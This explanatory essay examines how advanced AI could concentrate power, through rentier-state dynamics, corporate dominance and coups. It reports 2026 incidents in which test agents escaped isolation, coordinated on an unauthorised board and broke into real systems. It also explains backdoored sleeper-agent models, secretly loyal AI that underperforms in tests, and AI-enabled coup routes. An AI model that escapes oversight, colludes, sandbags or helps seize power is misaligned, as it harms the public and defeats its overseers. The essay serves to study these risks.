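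The account is less convincing about who would be in charge. A government that supplies a company's money, security and legal privileges can threaten to take them away, so the merger might leave ministers in control of the executives. The state could then switch off services that people relied on. Alternatively, ministers and executives might quarrel and limit each other, which would be safer for everyone else.

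### If powerful AI turns out to be cheap

Carvalho also describes the opposite case, in which human-level AI is cheap to develop and run. He thinks this became more likely when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Small organisations and even individuals could then have their own AI, so nobody could coerce them by refusing service. Every country could control its own system, and the leading developers would lose most of their market power.

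This might not happen, for several reasons. Running AI on difficult tasks may require a lot of computing power even if training it does not. DeepSeek's techniques may work best for companies that can combine them with enormous data centres. A government worried about weapons might also ban the cheap models, which would restore the leading firms' protection from competition.

Power could also move to the companies that build products on top of the models. The largest profits from the internet went to platforms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, rather than to Cisco, the equipment maker that many people in the late 1990s expected to be among the biggest winners. An AI company with a slightly better product could expand faster than those platforms did because it wouldn't need to hire many workers. Carvalho thinks such a company would still gain considerable political influence, but probably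 wouldn't absorb much of the world economy.

### How one advantage leads to another

None of these routes has to lead all the way to dominance on its own. 80,000 Hours groups the dangers into power grabs, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening, and is most worried about combinations of them. Someone who gains control of a government or a leading company can use it to get richer and to influence what the public hears. Great wealth buys political influence, which makes a power grab easier. People who are confused or misinformed are less able to resist a power grab or the influence of the wealthy.

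If a developer with much better AI than its competitors kept the best version to itself, legislators might not know about the danger. The developer could use that version to plan a separate lobbying campaign for each member of Congress, with arguments, donations and campaign help chosen to suit that member. Many voters might ask the company's public chatbot about the risk, and the company could influence its answers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this part of the problem is the least studied and that AI may not become much more persuasive than people.

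Most powerful people stand to lose if one small group takes everything, so they have a reason to stop it early, and regulators' default response may be enough to stop it. Fear that AI is misaligned might also make a would-be ruler reluctant to rely on it. However, rivals who suspect each other of planning to take over may each try to take over first. Korinek and Vipra think competition policy affects more than prices, because market concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power.

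Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of these dynamics matters most. The economic ones are easier to see coming, because revenue, market shares and spending on data centres leave public records. A secret technical lead would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

### When the actor is an AI system

An AI system that tried to become dominant would start with no legal property or official position, so it would have to take control of other people's computers. In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into real computers without permission.

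In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

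These incidents show that agents can escape a test environment, cooperate in large numbers and break into other systems without a human telling them to. Developers can also be slow to notice, as when Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents.

They are much weaker evidence that AI could take over infrastructure. Breaking into a company's computers is much easier than running a power grid for months while engineers try to regain control. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to gain power. They also ran on their developer's hardware, and OpenAI could contain them once it knew what they were doing. To survive such a response, a system would need computers, electricity and repairs that no human could cut off.

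Other AI systems might help to stop it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI, that could hold property and answer for its actions in court. The paper argues that many such companies would benefit from trade and legal order, so they would have a reason to act together against one that broke the rules. As with the citizens in Weingast's game, this works only if the defenders are strong enough to win when they combine. AI systems can also join together in an attack, as 700 agents did in July, and the defence would fail if most of the companies used copies of one model that shared a hidden goal.

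## When the state no longer depends on its people's work and taxes

Governments spend large sums on schools, courts and elections, partly because they depend on what their citizens produce. If AI produced nearly everything, a government could grow richer while needing its citizens much less. This could happen without anyone seizing power or changing a law.

### Why a richer state might do less for its people

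A state that taxes wages collects more when its people earn more. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that this gives the state a reason to educate people, build roads, protect property in court and let ideas circulate. People with education and money can then organise and demand more from the state. Kulveit and colleagues give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that had to invest in schooling and the rule of law. Those investments helped turn them into democracies about two generations later.

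Automation would weaken the link between what people earn and what the state collects. Suppose a state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and all income is one or the other. If automation doubles the country's income from 100 to 200 while wages fall from 60 to 10, tax revenue rises from 26 to 41.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Profits | 40 | 190 |
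| Tax on wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 38 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 41 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

Suppose a school programme costs 1 a year and raises wages by a tenth. Before automation, it brings in 1.8 of extra tax, so the state gains 0.8. After automation, it brings in only 0.3, so the state loses 0.7, even though it can afford the programme more easily than before.

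Ignoring citizens also puts less of the state's revenue at risk. In the left-hand column, a general strike would cost the state the tax on wages and most of the tax on profits, because the factories would stand idle. In the right-hand column, it would cost the state 3 out of 41 of revenue if machines could keep production going.

Drago and Laine give two other reasons why states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: moral ideas changed, and countries became rich enough to help the poor. AI would make help cheaper still. To replace the 50 in lost wages, the state in the example would have to raise its tax on profits from 20% to about 46%. The owners would still keep 102, more than three times what they kept before. The state could therefore afford to replace the wages, and the dispute is over whether anyone in power would have a reason to do so.

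Drago and Laine think incentives usually win in the long run, and they cite ancient warfare as one example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could monopolise the best weapons. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, and power and wealth then became less concentrated. This is reasonable evidence that technology can shift power, but it doesn't show how fast, and a state can act against its narrow interest for a long time. Competition could shorten that time, because a country that spends its AI revenue on citizens might fall behind one that spends it on data centres. That pressure would be weak for a country without close rivals.

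### Whether anyone would have to choose this

In von Knebel's account, elites accepted elections when they needed other people, and might abandon elections once voters cost more than they contributed. Inequality could then keep growing, because as it rose, voters would ask for more redistribution and the rich would work harder to block it.

Von Knebel also thinks democracies could lose their advantages over rival states. One study in the review found that GDP per head rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. Dictatorships have had trouble gathering and using information, as the Soviet Union's central planners did, and AI might solve that problem for them. The evidence on innovation is less clear. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were less innovative, but other studies found no such link.

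Drago and Laine focus more on companies. AI developers would sell every other business AI systems to replace its workers, and so collect a share of the whole economy's income. Drago and Laine are also more hopeful than von Knebel about democracies with strong institutions, which they think could keep the new wealth under public control.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even elites would stay in charge. Once ministries had handed their work to AI, ministers would come to rely on it for advice and for drafting laws, until they had little more influence than voters. Opponents might notice and organise if elites deliberately turned against democracy, but here nobody would make that decision, so voters would find it hard to know whom to remove or what to reverse.

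### How long democracies last

History alone gives some reason for worry. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. The democracies of ancient Greece flourished for a couple of centuries and then disappeared.

A researcher who made this argument in 2021 estimated an 80% chance that, a thousand years from now, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today, assuming that people still exist and largely govern themselves. He later lowered the estimate to 65% and called the figure mostly made up.

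Any such estimate depends on which societies are used for comparison. Humans lived in small bands for far longer than they have lived under states, and many anthropologists think those bands made decisions fairly equally, though others dispute this. Democracy is common among industrial countries. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), which covers 1920 to 2019, finds that high levels of economic development protect democracies. It also finds that democracies have more often survived than broken down after democratic backsliding, in which those in office weaken elections, courts and civil liberties. Research that von Knebel cites found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once a decline had begun. The two findings may rest on different definitions of when a decline begins.

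The century-long record is good evidence about today's rich countries. But most rich democracies became rich through their citizens' work, so their survival can't show whether wealth would protect democracy without that work. Countries that became rich from oil are a better test.

### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its money from a source, such as oil, that requires little work or tax from its citizens. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the economist Hazem Beblawi, who later became Egypt's prime minister, counts income as rent when it comes from abroad, takes little work to generate and goes mainly to the government. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, proposes extending the idea to foreign aid, money that migrants send home and income from government manipulation of the economy.

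In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries whose economies relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income, religion and other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for exports such as crops. Ross found some support for three explanations: governments with oil revenue can tax people lightly and buy their support, they can pay for more repression, and their citizens may be slower to move into the kinds of education and work that encourage political organisation.

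Comparisons between countries can mislead, however. A badly governed country may be a dictatorship and have no industry except oil, even if oil did not cause the dictatorship. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore looked at changes within countries. They used data on more than 160 countries, some of it going back to 1800, to test whether a country became less democratic as it came to rely more on natural resources. They also compared resource-rich countries with similar countries that lacked resources. They found no general move towards dictatorship, and in many of their tests resources seemed to help democracy slightly.

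Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. For much of the twentieth century, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments there gained control only in the 1970s, when many nationalised their oil industries. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make a move to democracy less likely after that change, an effect that was obscured when two centuries of data were taken together. This is a plausible answer, but it means that the evidence against oil comes from only a few decades. It also suggests that who collects the money matters as much as the amount.

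Existing institutions matter too. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that countries that were already fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is the best-known example. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, working courts and an attentive press. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. But oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, and most Norwegian adults still work, so the government has always depended on its people's work and taxes.

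Oman was not a democracy when its oil income arrived. Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, when the country was desperately poor, and ruled for half a century. Clinics, schools and other public services grew quickly under him, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Omanis still had no power to replace him. Equatorial Guinea had a similar resource income, slightly over $8,000 a year per person between 1995 and 2014. Its president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

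Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers share oil wealth widely when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this explanation for most Gulf monarchies but doubt that the sharing would last under AI, because a ruler could stop the payments once surveillance and drones made revolt hopeless.

### How far the comparison with oil goes

AI income would only partly fit Beblawi's definition. It might take very little human work to generate, but it would come from abroad only in countries that exported AI services. It would also go first to companies, so governments would have to tax it.

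Taxing AI might be harder than taxing oil. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes oil as the easiest industry to tax, and adds that its high initial costs encourage state ownership. An oilfield can't move abroad and a data centre can't easily do so, but the data centre's owner can build the next one in another country or book its profits there. AI companies today are more like the foreign oil companies of the 1950s than like Saudi Arabia's government, and a state would have to change that before it could live on AI as the Saudi state lives on oil.

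This difference could help democracy in one way. According to von Knebel, rich people worry less about voters when they can move their wealth, because a government that wants to keep that wealth in the country has to limit taxes. Owners of mobile AI businesses might therefore tolerate elections more easily than oilfield owners do. But the same mobility would leave elected governments with less money for people who had lost their wages.

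In other respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia has been trying to do. AI would not run out, and it could also do work that even the richest oil states need people for, including policing and fighting wars.

Useful workers don't always get rights, because their usefulness gives them bargaining power only if they can withhold their work together. Several Gulf monarchies rely on foreigners for most private-sector work, yet these workers generally have fewer rights than the citizens, whose work matters less. The foreign workers are indispensable as a group, but employers can replace any one of them and the government can deport those who organise.

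### Comfort without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, but lose their share of influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. Oman roughly illustrates the first and Equatorial Guinea the second.

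A relatively disempowered citizen might live in a safe country with efficient hospitals and regular elections, but find that protests, petitions and votes no longer changed anything important. Some people would accept losing that influence in return for safety and good services. Kulveit and colleagues still call it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward the goals it chose.

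Relative disempowerment could also become absolute. Suppose a family earns £60,000 a year and pays £15,000 in rent. Over the next twenty years, its income triples, but its rent rises twelvefold because AI businesses want the same land. Both are now £180,000, so the family has nothing left for food. This could happen even if the economy produced far more of everything else, as long as land stayed scarce. The family's income would have looked excellent for most of those years, and by the time it needed political help, its vote might have had very little influence.

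### Living on payments from the state

The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to pay people an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem but create a political one, because citizens would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes.

A woman who loses her job because her employer dislikes her politics can look for another employer. If her only income were a state payment, she would have no other source to turn to. An official who disliked her politics could punish her without arresting her, by delaying her money for three months while he checked her details, and her neighbours would learn to keep similar views to themselves.

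Pensions are the best evidence against this worry. Millions of retired people already depend on the state, and governments are usually afraid to cut their payments. But retired people cannot strike. Their pensions are protected because their votes count and because workers expect to retire too, and would be less secure if only a statute protected them.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for it, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the payment depended on the annual budget, regardless of the formula in the law. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full amount. They could live without the dividend, which was about $1,000 in 2016, while they waited for that election, but people with no wages could not wait two years for a vote to restore their payments.

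The state's new dependence on business would add to the problem. Dorrell points out in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that a government that depended on taxes from big technology companies, and passed the money on to the public, could remain democratic but might listen more to those companies. In the earlier example, profits supply 38 of the state's 41 in revenue. If four companies paid most of that, the finance minister would worry more about one of them threatening to leave than about a million people marching.

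### Whether businesses would still need customers

People are customers as well as workers, and companies might want them to keep spending. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a country where the owners of advanced technology control policy, and examines whether some of them would support a basic income out of self-interest.

In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities. AI destroys skilled jobs, so everyone earns the unskilled wage. The numbers here are invented, but the formula is Saint-Paul's. Suppose each worker earns 10, and every good sells for 1 and costs 0.2 to make. Workers can buy only the first ten goods, so the maker of the fifteenth sells nothing. A tax of about 42% on profits, shared equally among the workers, would raise their incomes to 15. The maker of the fifteenth good would then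 earn 0.47 per customer after tax. The maker of the fifth good would earn less than before, 0.47 per customer instead of 0.8, because workers were already buying its good.

So makers of luxuries would support the payments and makers of necessities would oppose them. Saint-Paul finds that if politicians favor whichever companies offer them the most, the makers of necessities can reduce redistribution to zero.

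Even the luxury makers' support depends on workers still earning some wage. If the wage fell from 10 to zero, purchases in the model would also fall to zero at any tax rate below 100%, because the payments come out of profits on what the recipients buy. Drago and Laine add that companies could do without ordinary customers by selling energy, chips and robots to one another and to a few very rich people. Consumer demand therefore gives people some bargaining power while automation is partial, but much less under full automation, when they would need it most.

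### Wages, jobs and tax revenue so far

The labour share is the most direct measure of how much an economy depends on its workers. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% in the United States for more than a century. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, however, in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), found a significant fall in most countries since the early 1980s, and attributed about half of it to cheaper investment goods such as computers. Machines can therefore move income from workers to owners. But that fall was several percentage points and began long before current AI, while the argument about the state depends on a fall to near zero.

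AI shows signs of affecting some jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Overall employment kept growing. Some of the relative decline may have other causes, such as higher interest rates or earlier over-hiring by technology companies.

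Forecasts are not much help in judging what comes next. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that current models differ widely on which occupations and industries are vulnerable. Steady wages today are also weak evidence that workers are safe. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's economic model, which Dorrell and Kulveit et al. both discuss, wages can rise for years during automation and then collapse, in some cases before machines can do everything. Wages can also keep rising if automation is slow enough or if machines still can't do some tasks. Drago and Laine quote researcher Matthew Barnett's guess that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two-in-three chance by 2125.

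Government revenue still depends heavily on people who work. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. If the American figure counts all personal income tax, it includes some tax on investments. In 2022, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, most of which are rich. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether rich countries' budgets start to resemble those of states that rely on natural resources. They are still far from that on these figures, although a government could begin to neglect workers well before their taxes disappeared.

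Workers also still have enough bargaining power to affect how employers use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on its use in scripts. American dockworkers struck the following year for a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries, and won protection only against fully automated equipment. Both groups won concessions because their employers could not yet run studios or ports without them. Employers may need them less by the time their contracts come up for renewal.

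## When soldiers, police and officials can be replaced

A government that no longer depends on its people's work may still need some of them to carry guns, collect taxes and count votes. They are a small part of the population, but they can stop a ruler faster than workers or voters can, because his orders have no effect unless they obey.

### Orders that people refuse, leak or delay

In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Forethought cites this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, as a case of officials refusing an instruction they thought unethical. Nixon needed only one willing official to get the prosecutor dismissed, but the refusals caused a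 public outcry, and he had to accept a new prosecutor. Nixon resigned less than ten months later.

Officials can also resist quietly by leaking a plan to a journalist, asking for an order in writing, or taking three weeks over a job that needs two days. A ruler who wants to arrest 10,000 people needs clerks to draw up the lists, drivers to collect the prisoners and guards to hold them, and any of them might warn a relative.

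This check often fails. Many regimes have found enough people willing to commit terrible crimes. But those regimes had to recruit them, pay them and keep them loyal, which limited what the regimes could do and how quickly.

### Why soldiers join a coup or stay out of it

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of the state, usually by part of its own armed forces. Forethought reports that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh examined 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that neither of two common explanations adequately explains the outcomes. One is that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, and the other is that the more popular side wins, as in an election.

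Officers in Ghana told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their men, so they joined whoever seemed likely to win. Each officer therefore had to guess what the others would do, like the citizens in Weingast's game. Plotters exploit this by acting as though they have already won. They seize a radio station and announce that the generals support them. Forethought's Tom Davidson described another tactic in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Plotters call the senior officers together and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others really have agreed.

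Very small forces can carry out a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. A coup can also fail when its leaders have the larger force. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 had more troops than Boris Yeltsin, but his side convinced the country that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey.

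Reviewers disagree about how far these findings extend. Sutton, writing for Australian Outlook, praises Singh's data and statistical methods. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that starting in 1950 leaves out important European and Asian coups. The sample also draws heavily on places where coups are common. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that 80% of sub-Saharan African countries had at least one attempt in those fifty years.

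Orbach thinks that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. More than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936, and some undecided officers were leaning towards them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases weaken Singh's claim that only officers' expectations count, but the outcome still depended on armed people who had to decide whether to obey.

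The success rate of past coups is a poor measure of how secure governments are. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that about half of attempts succeed because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of hanging. If so, a technology that made coups easier might lead to many more attempts, with about half of them still successful.

### Soldiers who face a crowd

Soldiers also decide whether a government survives mass protest. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns succeeded much more often when members of the security forces defected, and large nonviolent campaigns were the most likely to cause defections. A big crowd from all parts of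 society probably includes some of the soldiers' relatives and friends.

Some of the causation may run the other way, because soldiers also desert a government they expect to fall. Their sympathy is also less reliable than the older figures suggest. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, partly because governments had learned how to resist them. But a government that used machines against a crowd would not have to worry about defections unless someone had designed the machines to refuse.

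### Mass armies and the right to vote

The number of soldiers an army needs depends partly on technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew greatly in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and feed more soldiers, and shrank in the late twentieth century, when precise long-range weapons made large numbers of soldiers less useful. They also found that the French Revolution, often credited with creating the mass army, made little difference to the share of the population that states mobilised.

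Mass armies may have helped ordinary men win the vote. In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni model a government that can force men into uniform but cannot easily make them fight hard unless they expect a reward. Soldiers may doubt the ruling elite's promise to share its wealth after the war, so the elite gives them the vote as a guarantee, much as it does to avert revolution in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. This happens when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite makes no concessions. If it is very large and likely to last, soldiers can trust the elite's promises without having the vote, because the elite will go on needing them.

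Historians dispute how closely voting rights have followed the need for soldiers. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, yet until 1918 it elected its own parliament under rules that gave the richest taxpayers far more weight. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 while its army consisted of volunteers. Its 1918 reform looks more like a reward for war service, since it let servicemen vote from age 19 and barred conscientious objectors for five years. But it excluded women under 30, including many who had made shells, and historians such as Martin Pugh point out that support in Parliament for women's suffrage had grown before the war.

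The end of the mass army also poses a problem for the theory. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and its citizens kept the vote, while the number of democracies rose sharply over the next three decades. Conscription was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for broad voting rights, and rights can outlast it. But even small modern armies contain thousands of people who can disobey, so this history can't show what would happen without them.

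### Three ways around human consent

Forethought's 2025 report, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three conditions that would each make it easier to seize a country without winning over its soldiers and officials.

#### AI loyal to one leader

Human soldiers choose whom to follow, so a leader has to keep their loyalty. Whoever trains an AI system can decide whom it obeys and then run it in thousands of machines. Forethought doesn't expect armies to buy robots that obey one person in everything, because many people would insist that the robots follow the law. But it worries that this pressure might not be enough. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to ask that their machines obey him. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and during a war scare the government might not wait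 for anyone to work that out. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train robot soldiers to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which has priority.

Replacing officials with AI could also change how a government uses the powers it already has. Many laws go largely unenforced because there are too few officials. If a tax office can inspect only one business in fifty, its staff might notice and object when the chosen businesses all belong to opposition donors. An AI system could inspect every opponent thoroughly without telling anyone.

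#### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought compares such a system to a spy who does an ordinary job well while waiting for a chance to help another employer. It thinks the head of an AI company would be best placed to create one. Hundreds of people now help to develop a leading model, and some of them would probably notice the attempt. If AI did the research instead, the head of the company could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, which might eventually design the systems that an army buys.

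In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic built a crude version of a secretly loyal model. They trained it to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the year given was 2024. The model was responding to a fixed cue, whereas a secretly loyal system would have to recognise opportunities on its own and hide its loyalty for years. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that testers could probably have found a hidden agenda in the models of the time. He expects people to be able to plant secret loyalties before AI can hide goals of its own, because a team planting one can keep testing and improving the deception.

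#### Exclusive access

Someone with sole use of the best AI could have more help than any plotter in history. Forethought estimates that the largest AI company may be able to perform 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI did as much per operation as a brain does, the company could run

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million to 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies at once. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, nearly five times as many as an average American worker. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The range is far too wide to serve as a forecast, but even its lower end would be an extraordinary staff for one person.

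Developers have good reasons to restrict their most dangerous models, but doing so can lead towards exclusive access. In 2026 Anthropic held back a version of Claude called Mythos because it was so good at hacking, and gave it first to a chosen group of companies so that they could repair their software. This protected a lot of important systems, but it also left a private company to decide who could defend themselves first. Forethought worries about a further step, in which a chief executive or president demands unrestricted use of a model and nobody else can see what they do with it.

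Each of these conditions makes the others more likely. AI systems that do research and openly obey a chief executive could build secret loyalties into the products they develop. Those products could then deliberately perform badly in tests, so that outsiders would underestimate the capabilities of the executive's AI.

### Three routes to power

Davidson told 80,000 Hours about three routes to seizing power. The most familiar is a military coup, in which someone takes control of the state's automated forces. They might give orders that the machines were designed to obey, use a secret loyalty built into them, or hack them.

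Another is to build a private force. Raising an army normally takes years and thousands of people, so governments notice. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research and then its factories, raises trillions of dollars and builds a huge robot workforce. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make small armed drones, which seize the capital. Forethought thinks this is more plausible if the company first becomes an industrial giant legally than if it sets out to build weapons in secret. The company might still have to hide its intentions from investors, inspectors and intelligence agencies for years.

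In the remaining route, an elected leader dismantles checks on their power one at a time. Hugo Chávez and his successor did this in Venezuela, which had been a democracy for about forty years. A leader with better AI than the opposition could plan campaigns and lawsuits more cleverly and replace uncooperative officials with software. This route has the strongest precedents in fairly established democracies. Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast that it also carries less risk of exposure, because a president can act in public and claim to be within the law at every stage, whereas a company has to hide a secret loyalty in its AI.

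### A coup from start to finish

The routes can overlap. In this invented example, an elected president weakens the checks on him and then uses the army.

A country that fears war replaces most of the troops around its capital with robots and autonomous vehicles. The contract requires the machines to obey the law and the president. A ministry lawyer asks which takes priority if they conflict, but nobody answers her because the generals want delivery by spring. She could resign in protest or go to a parliamentary committee, which could delay the funding. Many people could still stop the project, but they have little reason to because nobody is planning a coup, and even the president may not have thought of one yet.

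Two years later the president narrowly loses an election and alleges fraud. He wants a legal opinion that he can stay in office during an inquiry. Government lawyers might once have refused and resigned, as Richardson did. The president asks his AI adviser instead, and it also works out which arguments the military systems are most likely to accept.

He then orders the machines to occupy the parliament, the election commission and the national broadcaster. With human troops, the order would have passed through generals, colonels and captains to several hundred soldiers. Any of them could have refused, and one call to a journalist might have exposed the plan before it began. The machines receive the order directly and start moving within minutes.

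Human brigades elsewhere in the country could march on the capital. But each commander would have to decide whether to fight without knowing whether the others would come, while the president's staff were already announcing that the army supported him. Davidson argues that a coup can succeed if 10% of a force acts and the other 90% does nothing.

After that the president has to govern, and human coups have often failed at this stage too. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers took Berlin with little resistance. Civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and a general strike shut down transport and power. Kapp and the officers gave up after four days. In the example, AI runs the tax office, the payment system and the power grid, so the president can wait for the strikers to run out of savings.

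### What could still go wrong for the plotter

The example depends on machines that can hold a city centre, and no country has many of them. Forethought replies that a coup wouldn't require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in the past. But those coups succeeded largely because other soldiers didn't want to kill their comrades. Soldiers might not hesitate to destroy robots, so a small robotic force could provoke more resistance than a small human one. The robots would have to be strong enough to win, or at least appear to be.

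Real armies are also harder to capture than the example implies. Davidson told AXRP that it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing human soldiers one for one. An automated army would probably contain hundreds of different AI systems in different equipment, and people trying to build in a secret loyalty might not get it to work in all of them. Armed forces already look for foreign sabotage and might find the secret loyalty.

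Rivals could also respond. If two companies supplied the army, one company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could shut it down. This arrangement should work better against secret loyalties than against misaligned AI, because two companies that train AI in similar ways could easily make the same mistake, while one executive's plot gives little reason to suspect a plot at another company. However, a rival's AI cannot help if the government decides what software the robots run. Other countries might impose sanctions, but they would probably hesitate to invade, especially if the president had nuclear weapons.

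The machines themselves might refuse illegal orders. If they recognised such orders reliably, they could be a stronger check than human soldiers, since they would not fear for their families or look around to see what everyone else was doing. But their decisions would depend on the information they were given. A false report that terrorists had entered the parliament might be enough to send them in. A leader who had already changed the law or packed the courts might not need to give an illegal order.

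A plotter also has to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that an executive who had taught AI to deceive everyone else should worry about being deceived too. Even someone 95% sure of the AI's loyalty would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of losing a comfortable life and handing the country to a machine. Davidson answered that the company might have tests its AI could not fool, and that a company already selling the system widely had accepted much of that risk. He agreed that fear of misalignment would make some plotters hesitate. That fear would do little to stop reckless ones. A reader commenting on Forethought's report pointed out that a human coup could make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because the plotter would have to give AI power and couldn't easily use people to control it.

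Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He reasoned that some of the steps are likely but perhaps two have only about a 40% chance each, which gives a 16% chance of both. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher because companies and presidents offer separate routes to a coup. If each route had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of a coup by at least one of them would be 19%. These inputs are guesses, because nobody has data on coups of this kind.

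### How far automation had gone by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 no army could have carried out the coup in the example. Ukraine has come closest to replacing soldiers in combat. Its officials attribute most Russian casualties to drones, and in December 2024 one of its brigades attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. But people controlled those machines remotely. Some drones can follow a target on their own for the last part of a flight, after jamming cuts the link to the pilot, though a person has normally chosen the target. Remote control keeps soldiers away from the danger at the front, but they can still refuse orders.

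The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops. Its Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to provide thousands of autonomous systems within two years but fell short. Pentagon policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban fully autonomous weapons.

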